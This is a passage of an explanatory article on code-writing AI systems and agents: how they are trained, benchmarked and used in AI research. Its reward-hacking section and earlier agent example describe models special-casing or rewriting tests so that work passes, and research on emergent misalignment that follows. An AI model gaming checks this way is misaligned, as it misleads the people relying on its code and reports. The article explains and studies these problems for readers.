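# AI systems that write code and help build AI

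## What code-writing AI systems are and what building AI involves

Code-writing AI systems turn a request in ordinary language, or the first lines of a program, into code that a computer can run. Nearly all of them use a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and computes what is likely to come next. Developers set the function's internal numbers by fitting it to enormous quantities of text. They then run it repeatedly to produce a sentence, a page or a program, one fragment at a time. The companies behind the best-known models, including OpenAI and Anthropic, also write a lot of software, much of it for training the next models. A tool for programmers is therefore also a tool for building AI, and people easily mistake evidence about one use for evidence about the other.

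A code model is a language model trained to write computer programs as well as, or instead of, ordinary text. Few leading models now only write code. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the announcement of the company's newest models in November 2026, covers slides, spreadsheets and legal assignments as well as code.

Large programs consist of many files, which programmers keep in a repository, a shared store that records every change and who made it. To change the software, a programmer opens a pull request, which shows the proposed change line by line. A colleague reviews it and, if satisfied, merges it into the shared version. Automatic checks usually run before the merge. The most familiar is the unit test, a small program that feeds a known input to a piece of code and compares the output with the right answer. A unit test covers only the cases its author thought of, but it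 takes seconds and needs no human judge, so developers use unit tests both to train code models and to grade them.

### Completion, chat and agents

Suppose a public library's website computes late fines, in cents, with this function (a named piece of program that other parts can call):

```python
def fine(days_late):
    return 20 * days_late
```

A library charges a fine of 20 cents per day, and a unit test confirms that `fine(10)` returns 200. The library then caps the fine at five euros.

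With completion, the model works inside the editor, the program in which programmers write code. The programmer opens the right file, types a note saying that fines stop at five euros, and begins the new line with `return`. Grey text appears after the cursor: `min(20 * days_late, 500)`, where `min` picks the smaller of two numbers. The programmer accepts it with one key press. The model saved some typing and perhaps a look at the manual, but the programmer had to find the file and work out what to change, and still has to run the tests.

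In a chat window such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, the programmer pastes in the function and asks for a cap. The model returns a rewritten function with a sentence of explanation, and the programmer copies the function back into the file. The programmer can also ask what an error message means or which of two designs is better. But in basic chat, the model has only the pasted text to work from. If a separate script for reminder letters does its own multiplication, the rewrite won't change it, and the letters will still list eight euros for a reader whose online account shows five.

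A coding agent is a model that runs in a loop, reading files, editing them, running commands and reacting to the results. The harness is the software around the model that gives it these tools, along with memory and instructions. Here the programmer types one sentence, "Cap late fines at five euros everywhere." The model first outputs a command to search the repository for the word "fine". The harness executes the command and passes back the result, which includes the forgotten letter script. The agent edits both places and runs the tests. One old test fails because it still expects 800 cents after 40 days. The agent changes the expected number to 500, adds a test for the cap, runs all the tests again and opens a pull request.

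A careful reviewer would check that altered test most closely. The old number was out of date in this case, but an agent can make any failing test pass by rewriting it, and a final report of "all tests passed" doesn't show whether the rewrite was justified.

In real use, the cycle is much the same but longer. *Claude Code vs Codex* (2026), a comparison of Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents by the French business site JDN, describes an agent exploring a repository, modifying several files, running tests, diagnosing a failure and starting over. When JDN's testers gave Codex clear instructions and precise goals, it sometimes worked for more than five hours at a stretch. Users can set how much an agent may do without asking. Sharma, in *OpenAI unveils GPT-5-Codex with GitHub reviews and IDE tools*, lists three settings for Codex as of September 2025: read-only, with explicit approval needed for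 anything else; freedom to act inside the project's folder, with approval needed outside it; and full access to the computer's files and the network.

Several agents can also work on the same job. TechRadar's *‘It feels like working with another staff-level engineer’* describes a demonstration in which an Anthropic engineer asked the company's model Claude Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. Over eight days, more than 1,000 agents wrote, tested and reviewed code, and produced a prototype that boots. Anthropic chose the example and reported the results itself, so the demonstration shows what can happen under favourable conditions but doesn't show how often such projects succeed.

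### The two meanings of Codex, and the versions now in use

OpenAI has used the name Codex for two different things. The 2021 Codex was a code model, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 trained further on public code. GitHub, a company that hosts code repositories, built its completion tool Copilot on that model. The current Codex is a coding agent. The trade site ITPro reported that it launched in May 2025. By that September, programmers could use it from a terminal (a window for typed commands), an editor, the web or a phone, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025).

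OpenAI caused some of the confusion by also using "Codex" for a while in the names of the models that drive the agent. It released GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.2-Codex in December, which Harvey (2025), in *OpenAI Just Laid Out Its 2026 Roadmap*, described as "a new coding model for its coding agent, Codex". In February 2026 it released GPT-5.3-Codex and a Codex app, which had a million active users in its first week, according to the blogger thezvi in *Claude Code #4*. OpenAI dropped the suffix for the GPT-6 models. A 2021 test score for "Codex" therefore refers to one model producing short pieces of code, while a 2026 usage figure for "Codex" refers to a harness with whichever model the user has selected.

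Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, has kept its name while the models under it have changed. Techzine's *Claude Code 2.1.0 aims at autonomous software development* dates its introduction to February 2025, together with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The harness also changes quickly. Version 2.1.0 came out in January 2026, and the newest version on oaoage's *Claude Code の版ごとの変更点（日本語）*, an unofficial Japanese list of releases, is 2.1.332, dated 25 November. OpenAI likewise updated the Codex harness when it released *GPT-6 Astra* in September.

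As of late November 2026, paying Codex users can choose GPT-6.2 Astra, the stronger and more expensive model, or GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday work, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026). Infobae adds that OpenAI selected the tests behind every performance figure in the announcement, and that none of the figures were measured independently. Both models are also available in Copilot, as Mint's *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol arrive in GitHub Copilot* reports. Copilot now offers agents and code review as well as completion. Claude Opus 5.5 was the default model in Anthropic's Claude Code in September, and Anthropic still recommends it for daily use. The newer Fable 5.2, meant for hard, open-ended jobs, is also available in Claude Code, according to the Russian site The Geek's *Anthropic выпустила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2*.

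| Date | Release | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | GitHub Copilot (preview) | Completion in the editor, on the 2021 Codex model |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | General chat, soon in wide use for code |
| February 2025 | Claude Code | Anthropic's agent, at first a command-line tool, by Techzine's account |
| May 2025 | Codex | OpenAI's agent, dated by ITPro |
| September 2025 | GPT-5-Codex | A version of GPT-5 that OpenAI tuned for its agent |
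| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | New models for both agents within days, as thezvi noted |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 | The leading models for the two agents in JDN's comparison |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claude Fable 5.2 | The newest models, which Infobae and TechRadar describe |

Developers replace AI models faster than researchers can finish careful studies of them, so most of the measured evidence on AI and programming is about models that are no longer current.

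### What the work of building AI consists of

Training a model means running a program for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips to adjust billions of numbers in the model. Running that program is only part of the work, and a failure in any part can delay the whole project. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's researchers designing improvements, writing tests of model performance, building the infrastructure to try ideas at scale, catching faults during training, and adding the ideas that worked to a main training run.

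Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer breakdown. Epoch AI is a research institute that tracks trends in AI, and O\*NET is the database economists use to look up the tasks that make up about 1,000 American occupations. Its entries for computer scientists are too broad to be useful here; one reads, in effect, "analyse problems to develop solutions involving hardware and software". Epoch's staff therefore wrote their own list of more than sixty tasks in six phases. The table follows an imaginary project through these phases, in which a team suspects that its model handles long documents badly. The last column shows how much programming each phase involves, which is inferred from the phase's contents because Epoch does not sort the phases this way.

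| Phase | What it covers | In the example | Mostly programming? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where resources go | Is the weakness worth a month of two people's time? | No |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Train two small models, one with more long documents in its data | No |
| Build | Code and datasets | Write the software that collects the documents and the test that scores the models | Yes |
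| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Start both runs, and restart one after a chip fails | In part |
| Analyse | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Work out whether the gain exceeds chance variation and would hold in a larger model | In part |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Persuade the team in charge of the main training run | No |

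Only "build" is entirely programming. Epoch divides "run" into monitoring runs in progress, keeping large clusters of chips working, and keeping the service reliable for users. All three require people who can program, but they spend much of their day watching, diagnosing and repairing. "Analyse" requires short programs to produce the graphs, and then somebody has to judge what the graphs mean.

OpenAI's researchers now use agents for more than "build" tasks. When the company sorted this use by Epoch's list, research and infrastructure code dominated in January 2026. By August, technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown noticeably, while high-level planning remained a minimal share. Programming is not always what agents do best. *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's November update, puts their unaided success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that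 serves models to users.

Epoch also rates each task from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. At 0, AI adds nothing. At 2, it assists while a person directs the work and reviews everything. At 3, it does large parts of the task under close direction. At 4, it leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves. At 5, it works from end to end with little or no human involvement. Epoch calls these ratings quite subjective. It also acknowledges that future systems might improve AI in ways that do not resemble human research at all, which a list of what people do now would miss.

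### Helping programmers, speeding up research, building a successor

Public discussion often conflates three claims about these systems. The first is that AI helps programmers finish the same work sooner. The second is that AI speeds up AI research, so that models' capabilities improve faster than they otherwise would. The third, and most far-reaching, is that AI builds its own successor alone.

Researchers can test whether AI helps programmers by giving comparable tasks to people with and without it. They can't run the same test on AI research as a whole, because that would require a second OpenAI doing the same research without agents. Indirect signs that AI helps have other possible explanations. For instance, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had also grown significantly.

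Faster programming speeds up research by a smaller factor, because programming is only part of the work. If programming takes a share *p* of a project's time and AI makes it *s* times as fast, the whole project becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times as fast. If programming is half the work and AI makes it ten times as fast, the project becomes about 1.8 times as fast. Even instantaneous programming would only make it twice as fast. The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that the mix of work stays fixed, but real teams can spend the hours they save on more experiments, until they run short of chips or good ideas. OpenAI likewise expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks.

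Recursive self-improvement, in the strict sense, is a process in which AI systems develop more capable successors without human work. OpenAI's November update defines it more loosely, as "the process by which AI accelerates the development of future AI systems", and by that definition any useful coding agent contributes to it. The company also uses "self-improvement" loosely in its safety classification. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released to the public with a "High" rating for self-improvement. According to Infobae, the rating means that the model speeds up research about as much as giving every researcher a very capable assistant engineer. The "automated research intern" that OpenAI said in September it had achieved carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide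 what to scale up or release.

Some insiders expect that to change soon. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a think tank, reads their letter as claiming that the companies are close to fully automating this research. That forecast goes well beyond what OpenAI reports about its current systems. Fortune (2026) explains that such calls stem from fear of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly become too capable for people to control.

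Specialists disagree about how likely that is. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University brought experts together in July 2025 and published the resulting report, *When AI Builds AI*, in January 2026. *When AI Builds AI* counts any use of AI that accelerates AI research and development as automation of that work. This definition is broad enough to include both main views of the growing use of AI inside the companies. Some observers see it as a step towards full automation, others as "a mundane extension of existing software tools". CSET found no consensus on whether progress would accelerate or level off. It also warned that new data might not settle the matter, because the two sides start from different assumptions about how AI research works. A rising share of automated tasks is equally consistent with a coming explosion in progress and an approaching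 bottleneck in the tasks that remain.

AI development could accelerate greatly while people are still involved. Epoch AI notes that, depending on the definition, an intelligence explosion could begin well before full automation, because AI would already be giving researchers substantial help. OpenAI's statement in November that humans are still central to AI development is evidence against AI building its successor alone today, but it doesn't establish how much AI has already sped up the research.

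## How a model learns to write code and how a coding agent works

The models behind today's coding agents learn mainly by predicting the text of existing programs and by attempting tasks that a computer can mark. OpenAI's 2021 Codex learned in the first way. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes how OpenAI built and tested it. Later researchers reused the paper's test, HumanEval, and its scoring method, pass@k.

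### The 2021 Codex

Chen and colleagues started from OpenAI's GPT models, which had learned from general text and could write almost no working programs. In May 2020 they collected 179 gigabytes of Python files from 54 million public repositories on GitHub. They removed files that looked machine-generated or had extremely long lines, which left 159 gigabytes. They then fine-tuned GPT models on these files, meaning they continued the models' training on this narrower body of text. The largest model had 12 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts.

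As in ordinary language-model training, the model learned to predict the next token, a fragment such as a word, part of a word or a run of spaces. It trained on 100 billion tokens, and nobody ran the code during this training. The team was surprised that starting from a GPT model gave no better final result than starting from an untrained one, though the GPT model reached that result faster. They suggest that there was so much code that the earlier training no longer mattered.

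To measure the result, they wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems. Each gives a function's name and a description in English, and the model has to write the rest. One problem is to add up all the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Unit tests, an average of 7.7 per problem, check whether the answer works. The team wrote the problems by hand because GitHub already held solutions to many published puzzles, and a model might have memorised those.

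Judging programs by running tests was a deliberate break with the usual practice of comparing their text with a reference answer. Text comparison is unreliable because correct programs can look quite different from each other, and a single wrong character can make a program incorrect. When Chen and colleagues calculated BLEU, a standard measure of how closely texts match, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

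| Model | Problems solved with one sample | Problems solved by at least one of 100 samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 11.6% | 27.7% |
| Codex, 300 million | 13.2% | 36.3% |
| Codex, 12 billion | 28.8% | 72.3% |
| Codex-S, 12 billion | 37.7% | 77.5% |

GPT-3 solved none of the problems. GPT-J, an open model from outside OpenAI, did better because about 8% of its training text was code from GitHub. (The paper's abstract gives 70.2% rather than 72.3% for Codex at 100 samples.) The team further fine-tuned Codex-S on short, correct functions, using about 10,000 contest and interview problems and 40,000 based on functions in open-source projects. They had the original Codex try each problem 100 times and dropped any it never solved, judging those to be either ambiguously described or too hard.

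The right-hand column somewhat overstates how useful the models are in practice, because a programmer who asks for help usually has no complete set of tests for picking a good program out of 100. Without tests, the best method the team found was to take the sample whose tokens the model gave the highest average probability. With this method, Codex-S solved 44.5% of the problems, compared with 77.5% when tests were used to pick the program. For about a third of the problems, the model could write a correct program but this method didn't pick it out.

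Chen and colleagues reported other weaknesses. Codex was trained on hundreds of millions of lines of code, more than any programmer sees in a career, yet they expected a strong student to outperform it after one introductory course. It sometimes called functions that didn't exist. It also struggled with long instructions. When they chained simple steps such as "convert the string to lowercase", each extra step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. Codex also mixed up which operations applied to which variables. When asked to subtract 4 from both `x` and `w`, it did so only for `x`.

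Chen and colleagues also found that Codex wrote worse code when the code already in the prompt contained subtle bugs, even if the prompt included an instruction to write correct code. The gap in quality between completions of buggy and clean prompts grew with the size of the model. A model trained to predict likely text will continue sloppy code with more sloppy code, because that is what usually comes next in a real file. They called this an alignment failure, meaning that the model could write better code but didn't do what the user intended. They warned that novices in particular might trust suggestions that looked right but were wrong.

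### How pass@k works

The figures for 100 samples are values of pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled programs passes all the tests. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues generated 200 programs for each problem, counted how many passed, and calculated how often a random choice of k programs from the 200 would include a success. If they had generated only k programs for each problem and counted the problems with a success, the result would have varied a lot from run to run.

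Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k programs from n. Of these choices, C(n − c, k) contain nothing but failures. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

and the score for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems. If there are fewer than k failures, every choice includes a success and the value is 1.

Suppose a model writes 10 programs for a problem, 3 of them pass, and we want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose 5 programs from 10, and 21 ways to choose 5 from the 7 failures. The estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 0.917.

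Suppose 3 of a model's 10 programs work, and five are drawn without putting any back. Each failure drawn leaves fewer failures among the rest, so the chance of drawing five in a row is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8 × 4/7 × 3/6, or 0.083. The chance of drawing at least one working program is therefore 0.917. Treating 3/10 as the model's success rate and computing 1 − (1 − 0.3)^5 gives a lower figure, 0.832. That formula in effect puts each program back after drawing it, so the same failure can come up more than once.

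The formula is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions equals the true value. Let p be the model's real success rate on the problem. The chance that k independent samples all fail is (1 − p)^k. The fraction C(n − c, k) / C(n, k) is the share of all possible sets of k samples in which every sample failed, so it averages exactly (1 − p)^k. The shortcut is biased because the curve (1 − x)^k bends. A success count that is too low by chance raises the estimated chance of failure more than a count that is too high by the same amount lowers it, so on average the shortcut overestimates the chance of failure.

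A small example shows the bias. If a model succeeds half the time and n = k = 2, the true pass@2 is 0.75. The two samples contain zero, one or two successes with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The formula gives 0, 1 and 1 in these cases, for an expected value of 0.75. The shortcut gives 0, 0.75 and 1, for an expected value of 0.625.

The average success rate also hides large differences in difficulty between problems. For three of the problems that Chen and colleagues print, a single Codex sample passes with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With 100 samples, success is practically certain on the first two but only about 39% likely on the third. That is why a model with a 29% success rate per sample still left more than a quarter of the problems unsolved after 100 samples.

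### Filling a gap in the middle

A model that only continues text is awkward to use in an editor because it can't take into account the code below the cursor. When a programmer is working in the middle of a file, that code may show how the rest of the program uses the missing piece.

Bavarian, Jun and colleagues at OpenAI solved this in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle* (2022) by changing the training data without changing the model's design. They cut documents at two random points into a beginning, a middle and an end, then put the middle last and added a special marker in front of each piece. The model still predicts one token after another, but by the time it reaches the middle, it has read both sides of the gap. In an editor, the software sends the code above the cursor, then the code below it, then the marker for the middle. The model writes until it produces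 an end marker, which signals that its text has joined up with the code below.

Bavarian and colleagues tested whether training on rearranged documents makes a model worse at predicting normal left-to-right text. They trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with half the documents rearranged and with none, for both code and ordinary language. The models trained on rearranged documents predicted left-to-right text just as well as the others and could also fill gaps. Fine-tuning a finished model to fill gaps took a lot of extra computation to reach a similar level.

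### AlphaCode and sampling on a large scale

Repeated sampling had worked surprisingly well for Codex. At DeepMind, Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) took it much further in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, which applied it to competitive programming. Contestants read a long problem statement that includes one or more example tests with answers, invent an algorithm and submit a program. A server then runs the program on hidden tests. Contestants lose points for wrong submissions, so AlphaCode could submit at most ten programs per problem.

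The AlphaCode team trained models of up to 41 billion parameters on 715 gigabytes of code from GitHub, then fine-tuned them on more than 13,000 contest problems. For a new problem, AlphaCode generated up to millions of programs. To vary the programs, the team had it write half in Python and half in C++, and added randomly chosen labels for problem type and difficulty to the prompts.

AlphaCode then filtered the programs by running each one on the example tests and discarding those that failed, about 99% of the total. Tens of thousands could still remain, but on roughly one problem in ten, no program passed.

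Many of the remaining programs were slight variations of the same solution, so submitting several of them would have wasted attempts. To avoid this, a second model generated new test inputs. AlphaCode ran the programs on these inputs and grouped those that gave the same outputs, which didn't require knowing the correct outputs. It then submitted one program from each group, starting with the largest. The largest groups were the most promising because correct programs tend to behave alike, while programs can go wrong in many ways.

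In simulations of ten recent contests on the website Codeforces, each with more than 5,000 participants, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3%, roughly the middle of the field. It solved 34.2% of the problems in the team's held-out set.

Li and colleagues also checked by hand whether programs that passed all the tests were correct. They looked at 50 HumanEval problems that one of their smaller models had apparently solved, and found the solution wrong in 30% of cases. The rate was 62% for their own contest data before they improved it. They then created many more tests by altering existing inputs, and kept an altered input only if 30 known correct solutions produced the same output. They also dropped problems whose tests all had the same answer, which a program could have passed by always printing "YES". These steps cut the rate of false passes to 4%, though another 42% of the apparent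 solutions were correct but too slow. In 2022 weak tests mainly inflated scores, but they do more harm once developers use test results to train the model.

### Reinforcement learning on tests

AlphaCode ran tests mainly to choose among finished programs. Reinforcement learning on tests uses the results to update the model, which changes the code it writes later. The basic cycle has five steps.

1. Take a task with an automatic check, such as the instruction to cap library fines at five euros together with tests for 10 and 40 days.
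2. Let the model make a group of attempts, say eight, with enough randomness that they differ.
3. Run each attempt in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty code can do no damage, and give it a reward of 1 if all the tests pass and 0 if any fails.
4. Compare each attempt's reward with the average of its group.
5. Adjust the model's parameters so that the tokens in above-average attempts become more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. Then go on to the next tasks.

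Many open projects carry out steps 4 and 5 with an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It gives each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The rarer successes are in a group, the larger the advantage each one gets. If all eight pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

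GRPO also limits how far a single lucky attempt can move the model. For an attempt with advantage A, let r be the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. Training maximises the smaller of r × A and r′ × A, where r′ is r limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε for some small ε. Once a good attempt's probability has risen by a factor of 1 + ε, raising it further in that round doesn't increase the quantity being maximised. A separate penalty grows as the model drifts from a fixed reference version of itself.

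Programming suits this method because a program, unlike an essay or a research plan, can be marked automatically and normally gets the same mark each time. Nobody has to read the millions of attempts. The model also isn't limited to copying human solutions, because an attempt can pass without resembling one.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* how they trained a model called R1-Zero at the Chinese company DeepSeek. They started with a language model that had received only general training on text, and skipped the usual next stage, fine-tuning on selected examples. They asked the model to write out its thinking before each answer, and rewarded it only for a correct final answer in the right format. During training, its score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and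 it began to check its own steps and try alternatives without being taught to. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers this work too, lists running a model's code as one way to check that it is correct.

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, so the team built the full DeepSeek-R1 in several rounds, alternating reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected examples. The rating on Codeforces problems rose from 1,444 for R1-Zero to 2,029 for DeepSeek-R1. The gain was smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, where the score rose from 43.2% to 49.2%. On Aider-Polyglot, another test of code editing, the largest jump, from 25.6% to 44.8%, came at a stage of fine-tuning on examples. Guo and colleagues credit that jump partly to added data on software engineering. Practice on self-contained problems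 evidently helped less with changing existing programs. DeepSeek-R1 also couldn't use tools, although its makers expected that to be easy to fix.

A contest program runs by itself in seconds, but a large project in a real repository may need particular versions of dozens of other programs before its tests will start. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), working at Meta, avoided this problem by not running any code. They gathered about 11 million pull requests from GitHub and selected those that fixed a reported bug. Their model read the bug report and the relevant files and proposed a change. The reward was −1 for a badly formatted answer and otherwise a number between 0 and 1, higher for a closer match between the text of the change and the one that human developers had merged.

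This reward is an odd choice because Chen and colleagues had found text similarity unreliable in the Codex paper. If the right line is `return min(20 * days_late, 500)`, a version with `5000` in place of `500` scores 0.98 on that line by Wei and colleagues' measure, although it lets fines reach fifty euros. A correct fix written with an `if` statement scores lower. Even so, the method worked better than one might expect. The 70-billion-parameter model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, using 500 proposed changes per issue and a further step that picked one with the help of tests. It also improved at mathematics and other tasks outside its training, whereas a comparison model trained to imitate examples got worse at such tasks on average. Training used at most about 51,000 past changes (1,600 rounds of 32), so even a crude measure seems to carry useful information.

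More recent projects mostly run the code, despite the trouble involved. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), on a model from Nvidia, describes reinforcement learning inside an agent's harness. Each attempt is a sequence of searches, edits and test runs on a software issue, and the reward depends on whether the final code compiles and passes the unit tests. Each training step covers 16 issues with 64 attempts at each, or 1,024 in all.

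When an attempt consists of fifty actions, a single mark at the end gives little information about which of them mattered, and a needless detour in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the decisive edit. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, restore the files to their state at a few chosen points in an attempt, then let the model take a different action and continue to the end. If the original attempt passed and the alternative failed, the original action gets the credit. The method requires extra computation and only works where the software can restore an earlier state reliably. The new branch may also fail by chance, for reasons unrelated to the action being tested.

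Good tasks are also scarce. *CodeMidas* (2026) generates tests automatically and then tries to filter out bad tasks. It has a model attack each task to check for leaked answers, and it reviews solutions to check that the tests graded them fairly. It keeps only tasks on which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because GRPO learns from differences in reward between attempts at the same task.

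The scale of such training has grown quickly. The AI company Reflection generated more than 100 million attempts in four weeks to train Beam, an open-weight model whose parameters anyone can download, using about 10,500 specialised chips, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). It averaged over 40 attempts per second across coding and other tasks. Reflection reports that results on its evaluations kept improving as it used more computation, with no sign of a plateau. It chose those evaluations itself, but the claim helps explain why companies keep investing in this stage of training.

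### One bug fix, step by step

A coding agent in use follows much the same steps as in training, but it works for a real user and receives no reward at the end. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains these steps in the version of Codex that runs on a programmer's own computer.

The harness first assembles a prompt containing general instructions for the model, a list of tools, the limits on what the model may do, any notes the user has written about the project, the current folder and finally the user's request. The most important tool runs typed commands, and others keep a plan or search the web. The model can only produce text, so it uses a tool by writing a request in a fixed format, with the tool's name and the details. The harness carries out the tool request, adds the result to the end of the prompt and runs the model again. This repeats until the model writes an ordinary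 message to the user instead of another tool request.

Suppose the library's website now shows some readers a fine of minus 60 cents, and the programmer types "Readers who return a book early get a negative fine. Fix it." A typical run might go like this.

The model requests a search for the word "fine", and the harness returns a list of matching lines. The model then requests the file with the `fine` function, which contains the line `return min(20 * days_late, 500)`. For a book returned three days early, `days_late` is −3 and the result is −60. The model writes a test that checks for a fine of 0 in this case and runs it. The test fails, which confirms the diagnosis.

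The model now changes the line to `return max(0, min(20 * days_late, 500))` and runs all the tests. The new test passes, but another fails because the amounts in the reminder letters no longer match the website. A search shows that the letter script has its own copy of the formula. The model replaces the copy with a call to `fine` and runs the tests again. Python stops with the message `NameError: name 'fine' is not defined`. The letter script has to import a function from another file before using it, so the model adds the missing import line. Now every test passes, and the agent opens a pull request with a short description of the change.

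A chat model could do any one of these steps, but the agent has the advantage of getting the error messages back automatically. The 2021 Codex would have had to get both files right on the first attempt, without seeing either fail. ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works* describes a similar sequence for a login bug and says the cycle sometimes repeats dozens of times.

Users can limit Codex's access to files and the network, but these limits cover only the commands that Codex runs itself. Bolin points out that external tools that users connect have to enforce their own limits.

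### Running out of room

A model has no memory of the previous step except what is in the prompt, so the harness sends the whole history each time: the instructions, every command and every result. If each of 100 steps adds 1,000 tokens, the history ends up 100,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent about five million tokens in total. Bolin explains that OpenAI avoids most of the repeated computation by storing and reusing the work already done on the beginning of the prompt. This only helps if the beginning stays exactly the same. An early version of Codex sometimes listed its tools in a different order from one step to the next, so the computation had to be repeated.

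Even with storage, a model is limited by its context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle at once, counting both what it reads and what it writes. Beam's window holds a million tokens, enough for several long novels, but a large repository can exceed that, and hundreds of test reports fill it quickly.

When the history passes a set length, Codex compacts it, replacing it with a much shorter record. At first, users had to start this with a command, and the model wrote a summary in plain words. Codex now does it automatically, and the shorter record includes an encrypted item meant to preserve more of the model's understanding of the conversation than a written summary would. Compaction can still lose information. If the shorter record omits the user's request to leave a certain file alone, the agent may later edit that file.

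A harness can also save room by dividing the job among several subagents, each of which runs its own loop with its own context window. One might search the repository for every use of `fine` while another reads the test reports. Each passes only a short answer back to the main agent, which then doesn't have to read the hundreds of lines they read. Subagents can work at the same time, which is how Anthropic could put more than 1,000 agents on its demonstration operating system. But they don't automatically share information about what they're doing, so two of them may change the same function in incompatible ways. The main agent also has to rely on reports it can't fully check without reading everything itself.

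### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning the reward or score without doing the task as intended. Return to the task of capping library fines, with one test that expects 200 cents after 10 days and another that expects 500 after 40. A model could submit this:

```python
def fine(days_late):
    if days_late == 40:
        return 500
    return 20 * days_late
```

Both tests pass, but a reader who is 30 days late still pays six euros. Programmers call this special-casing the tests. An agent with access to the test files can also rewrite or delete the test.

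In the training cycle, the special-cased function earns a reward of 1, the same as an honest solution, so GRPO makes both more likely. If the honest solution is hard to find and the trick is easy, most of the successful attempts will be tricks, and training will reinforce those. False passes in AlphaCode's samples were mostly luck, but a model under reinforcement learning can learn to produce them, because training selects for whatever produces them. Guo and colleagues say their method needs a reliable checker, hard questions and enough computing power.

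Developers can make cheating harder by keeping some tests hidden from the model, restoring the original test files before marking, and adding tests for cases like 30 days. The attacks on each task in *CodeMidas* serve the same purpose. These measures work best against tricks someone has already thought of, and a more capable model may find others.

More worryingly, a model that learns to cheat on coding tasks may also begin to behave badly elsewhere, which researchers call emergent misalignment. The idea goes back to a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues, which *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* summarises. They fine-tuned models on examples of insecure code, without reinforcement learning. The models then gave malicious advice and claimed that humans should be enslaved, although nothing in the examples mentioned such things. One explanation is that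 the training taught the models the general character of someone who does harm, and that writing insecure code was only one expression of it.

Anthropic tested whether reward hacking could have the same effect. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) used coding tasks from the company's real model training. It combined reinforcement learning with synthetic document fine-tuning, which is extra training on documents produced for the purpose. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes the resulting misalignment as strong and consistent. This result is harder to dismiss than the experiment with insecure code because the tasks came from real training, so a developer could run into the problem without meaning to teach a model anything harmful.

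In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute have since reported reproducing some of the effect outside the company. They have released their code, data and trained models.

*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a more reassuring result. The model learned reward hacks from reinforcement learning alone. Some depended on the situation, and it occasionally found new ones in unfamiliar tasks, but it didn't become hostile or deceptive in general. Outside its training, it did little more than try easy routes to success when they were available.

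The missing document stage is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, because extra documents can change whether a model interprets a trick as wrongdoing or as a clever way to win. But the two experiments also used different tasks, so comparing them can't isolate the cause. Even the milder outcome is a problem for anyone who relies on the code, which would still charge some library users six euros even if the model isn't malicious.

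## What programming benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets people compare models with one another and over time. HumanEval, the test OpenAI wrote for the 2021 Codex, consists of short, standalone functions. Fixing a bug in existing software requires first finding the few relevant lines among hundreds of thousands. SWE-bench was the usual test of that skill for about two years, until OpenAI, one of its main users, stopped using it in February 2026.

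### From a GitHub issue to a test

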